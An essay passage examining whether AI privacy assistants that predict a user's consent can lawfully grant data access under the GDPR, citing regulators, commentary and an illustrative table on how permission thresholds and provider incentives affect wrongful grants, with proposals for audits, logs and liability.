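The GDPR allows organizations to process personal data on five grounds besides consent. An airline needs a passenger's name to provide the flight she has bought, so it can rely on the contract. For an international flight, it may have a legal duty to collect her passport number. In these cases the model's prediction only determines whether the assistant sends the data, and the airline doesn't need that prediction to count as consent.

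Another ground is legitimate interest, which might cover a fraud check on her card. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) describes the test in its guide for organisations, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The organisation must have a clear purpose, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

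An organisation has to choose its legal ground for processing personal data in advance. Thomas Helbing's *Consent (Article 6(1)(a) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that the organisation generally can't switch to another ground later. A hotel that relied on predicted consent for marketing therefore couldn't simply claim a legitimate interest after a court ruled that the prediction didn't count as consent.

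*AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025), a literature review, points out that the GDPR may not apply to a person who runs an assistant for private purposes on her own device. That exemption covers only her own use, not the hotel's, and many assistants run on a company's servers rather than the user's device.

For sensitive data such as health records, consent must be explicit, meaning an express statement of agreement. The user's permission also doesn't settle what may happen to other people's data, and even a perfect prediction of her wishes wouldn't show what those people want. Her inbox contains messages from friends and colleagues, and the AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a guide for the public from October 2026, warns that her authorisation doesn't give her free use of their information.

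Some automated grants may also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Reading a calendar would rarely have such effects, but sending a medical history to an insurer might. Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that fully automated privacy decisions should be off until the user switches them on.

### Delegate or prediction

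One position treats the assistant as the user's delegate. A traveller who authorises a secretary to book her trips must pay for the hotel he chooses, even if she would have chosen another. *Delegation Rights* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that operate a user's accounts. It holds that the agent has no right of its own to enter a platform, but acts for the account holder within the scope of her permission. On this view, the question is whether she may delegate an action she could perform by hand.

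That argument concerns access to platforms, not consent to data processing. It is also strongest when the user has chosen the action and the agent only carries it out, whereas a permission model makes the choice as well.

The comparison with a secretary has other limits. A secretary owes his employer loyalty and can be held responsible for what he does, whereas software has no duties, and the company that built it decides how it evaluates a request. Consent also never binds a person as a contract does, because she can withdraw it at any time. A delegate's "yes" could at most make the processing lawful until she withdraws consent.

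India's Act provides for consent managers, registered intermediaries through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. A consent manager resembles a delegate in that it must act on the person's behalf and is accountable to her, but it passes on decisions that she has made.

The opposing view is that a prediction of consent is not consent. Morel and Fischer-Hübner call the lawfulness of fully automated consent in the EU "highly questionable", because consent without the user's involvement is neither informed nor freely given. The literature review also concludes that consent can't be fully automated. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) proposes an agent that would handle routine choices as a decision-support tool, not a legal proxy. The user would set up her profile, review high-stakes decisions and check past ones.

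This objection applies whatever the model's error rate. If a neighbour takes your bicycle because he is sure you would lend it, he may be right, and you may not mind, but you haven't lent it to him. If he had asked, you could have said no this time. Similarly, a model that matched all 100 of Omar's considered judgements would have served him well, but he still wouldn't have consented to the requests it granted without asking him.

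Defenders of delegation can reply that the consent people give today by clicking already means little. Cofone cites Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog's *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019) among work that attributes users' behaviour to manipulation and imbalances of power. Solove goes further in *Murky Consent* (2024) and describes most privacy consent as a fiction. A good prediction may well be closer to a user's endorsed preference than a hurried tap on a banner is.

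Critics are largely right that clicks are weak consent, but that doesn't make predictions a form of consent. If a click authorises little because the user didn't understand it, a grant she never saw can hardly authorise more. Solove proposes that such weak consent should permit only limited uses of the data, and that limit would suit predicted grants too. Clicking also takes time, which restricts how much a person gives away, while a model can approve hundreds of requests a day.

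Morel and Fischer-Hübner describe a compromise from earlier research in which the system holds the data in escrow, so that the user has time to object before the recipient gets it. This would prevent some wrongful grants, but it wouldn't produce legal consent, because a user who lets the period run out has only been inactive. The delay also suits sharing data with a marketing list better than booking a room that somebody else may take within the minute.

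### What regulators have said

Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists documents on AI agents from the European Data Protection Supervisor (November 2025), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (January 2026), the AEPD (February 2026) and Turkey's data protection authority (March 2026). The main gap is that these documents mostly address organisations that use agents to process people's data, which is a different problem from an agent giving permission on its user's behalf.

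The ICO, the British regulator, calls its report "early thoughts" and plans to update its guidance on automated decisions. It warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks. According to the law firm Covington, the ICO also says that explicit consent may be hard to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as using the system without sensitive data.

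A short section on managing consent in the AEPD's February guide recommends that people be able to give, change or withdraw consent partway through an agent's chain of steps, with separate choices for categories of data, processing and recipient. The guide expressly excludes domestic use.

Its October advice to the public is closest to the traveller's case. It lists "a consent given in your name" (in Spanish) among the errors an acting assistant can make, alongside a mistaken purchase. It tells users to require confirmation before the assistant accepts terms, and to avoid "always allow" unless they really need it and understand its scope. This practical advice doesn't settle whether the mistaken consent would be valid.

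The EDPB's 2026 summary of consent doesn't mention AI agents. *Anumati* (April 2026), a proposal for recording what agents agree to, notes that the EU's AI Office had published no technical guidance on consent between agents by then.

### When the provider gains from access

The company that trains the permission model may profit from the access the model grants. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many global technology companies for the EU, gave an example on 4 December 2026. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several companies had planned to train their AI models on private messages accessed through users' agents. They have now committed not to, and the regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR.

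The statement concerns training and doesn't accuse anyone of loosening permission settings. But a company with such plans would have had a reason to prefer a permissive model, and could have had one without a visible loss of accuracy. In this invented example, users would endorse 700 of 1,000 requests.

| | Strict setting | Permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful grants | 50 | 110 |
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 40 |
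| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Requests granted | 650 | 770 |

Both settings make 150 errors, but the permissive one gives the company access in 120 more cases and more than doubles the wrongful grants. With the earlier penalties of 20 and 1, it is about twice as bad for users. The company could still truthfully advertise it as equally accurate and less obstructive, and users would probably notice only the improvement.

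Companies also have reasons to be cautious, since a leak can drive away customers and lead to fines. Those reasons are weakest when the data stays inside the company, because nobody outside sees the error.

### Safeguards and liability

Publishing wrongful grants and wrongful refusals separately would show the difference between the two settings. The figures should also be broken down by whether the provider itself receives the data and by type of data, since an average can hide poor results for payment details.

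An outside auditor could test for self-interest by giving the model pairs of requests that differ only in the recipient. If the model approves sharing message histories with its own maker more often than with an unrelated company for the same purpose, the maker should have to explain why.

Auditors need logs for this work. The AEPD's guide recommends recording which information an agent processed, which sources it opened, which outside services it used, and enough of the settings to repeat a decision. A permission log would also need to include the model's probability, the threshold, and whether the user or the model gave the answer. An auditor could then calculate how many grants resulted from a change in the threshold. The assistant could also use the log to give the user a factual explanation, such as "four earlier approvals for hotels", which she could check more easily than a persuasive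 paragraph.

Users also need to be able to withdraw consent. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) turns the AEPD's advice into a checklist for buyers, which includes an activity history, a way to stop the agent immediately, and clear information on who receives data and whether the provider trains on it. The GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, so users should be able to turn a setting off with one tap if that is all it took to turn it on.

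Even after the user turns it off, another agent may carry on as if the consent still held, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* explains. The assistant may also have shared data already. If its first attempt to book a restaurant fails, it has still given that restaurant's booking service the user's address. The AEPD tells users to contact each outside service themselves to have such data deleted, which is hard for someone who never saw the list of recipients.

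Responsibility for an agent's mistakes is unsettled. The AEPD warns users that they may be responsible for actions they have allowed their agent to perform, but its guide for organisations lists shifting all responsibility to the user as a threat. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy.

There is a good case for making the provider liable when its model grants something outside the user's instructions, because the provider sets the threshold and can measure the errors. The permissive setting in the table would then cost it money. But a provider that is liable only for its model's grants could protect itself by asking the user to approve everything, so that the user would be responsible for every mistake. To prevent this, the provider would also have to be liable for prompts that it knows people approve without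 reading.
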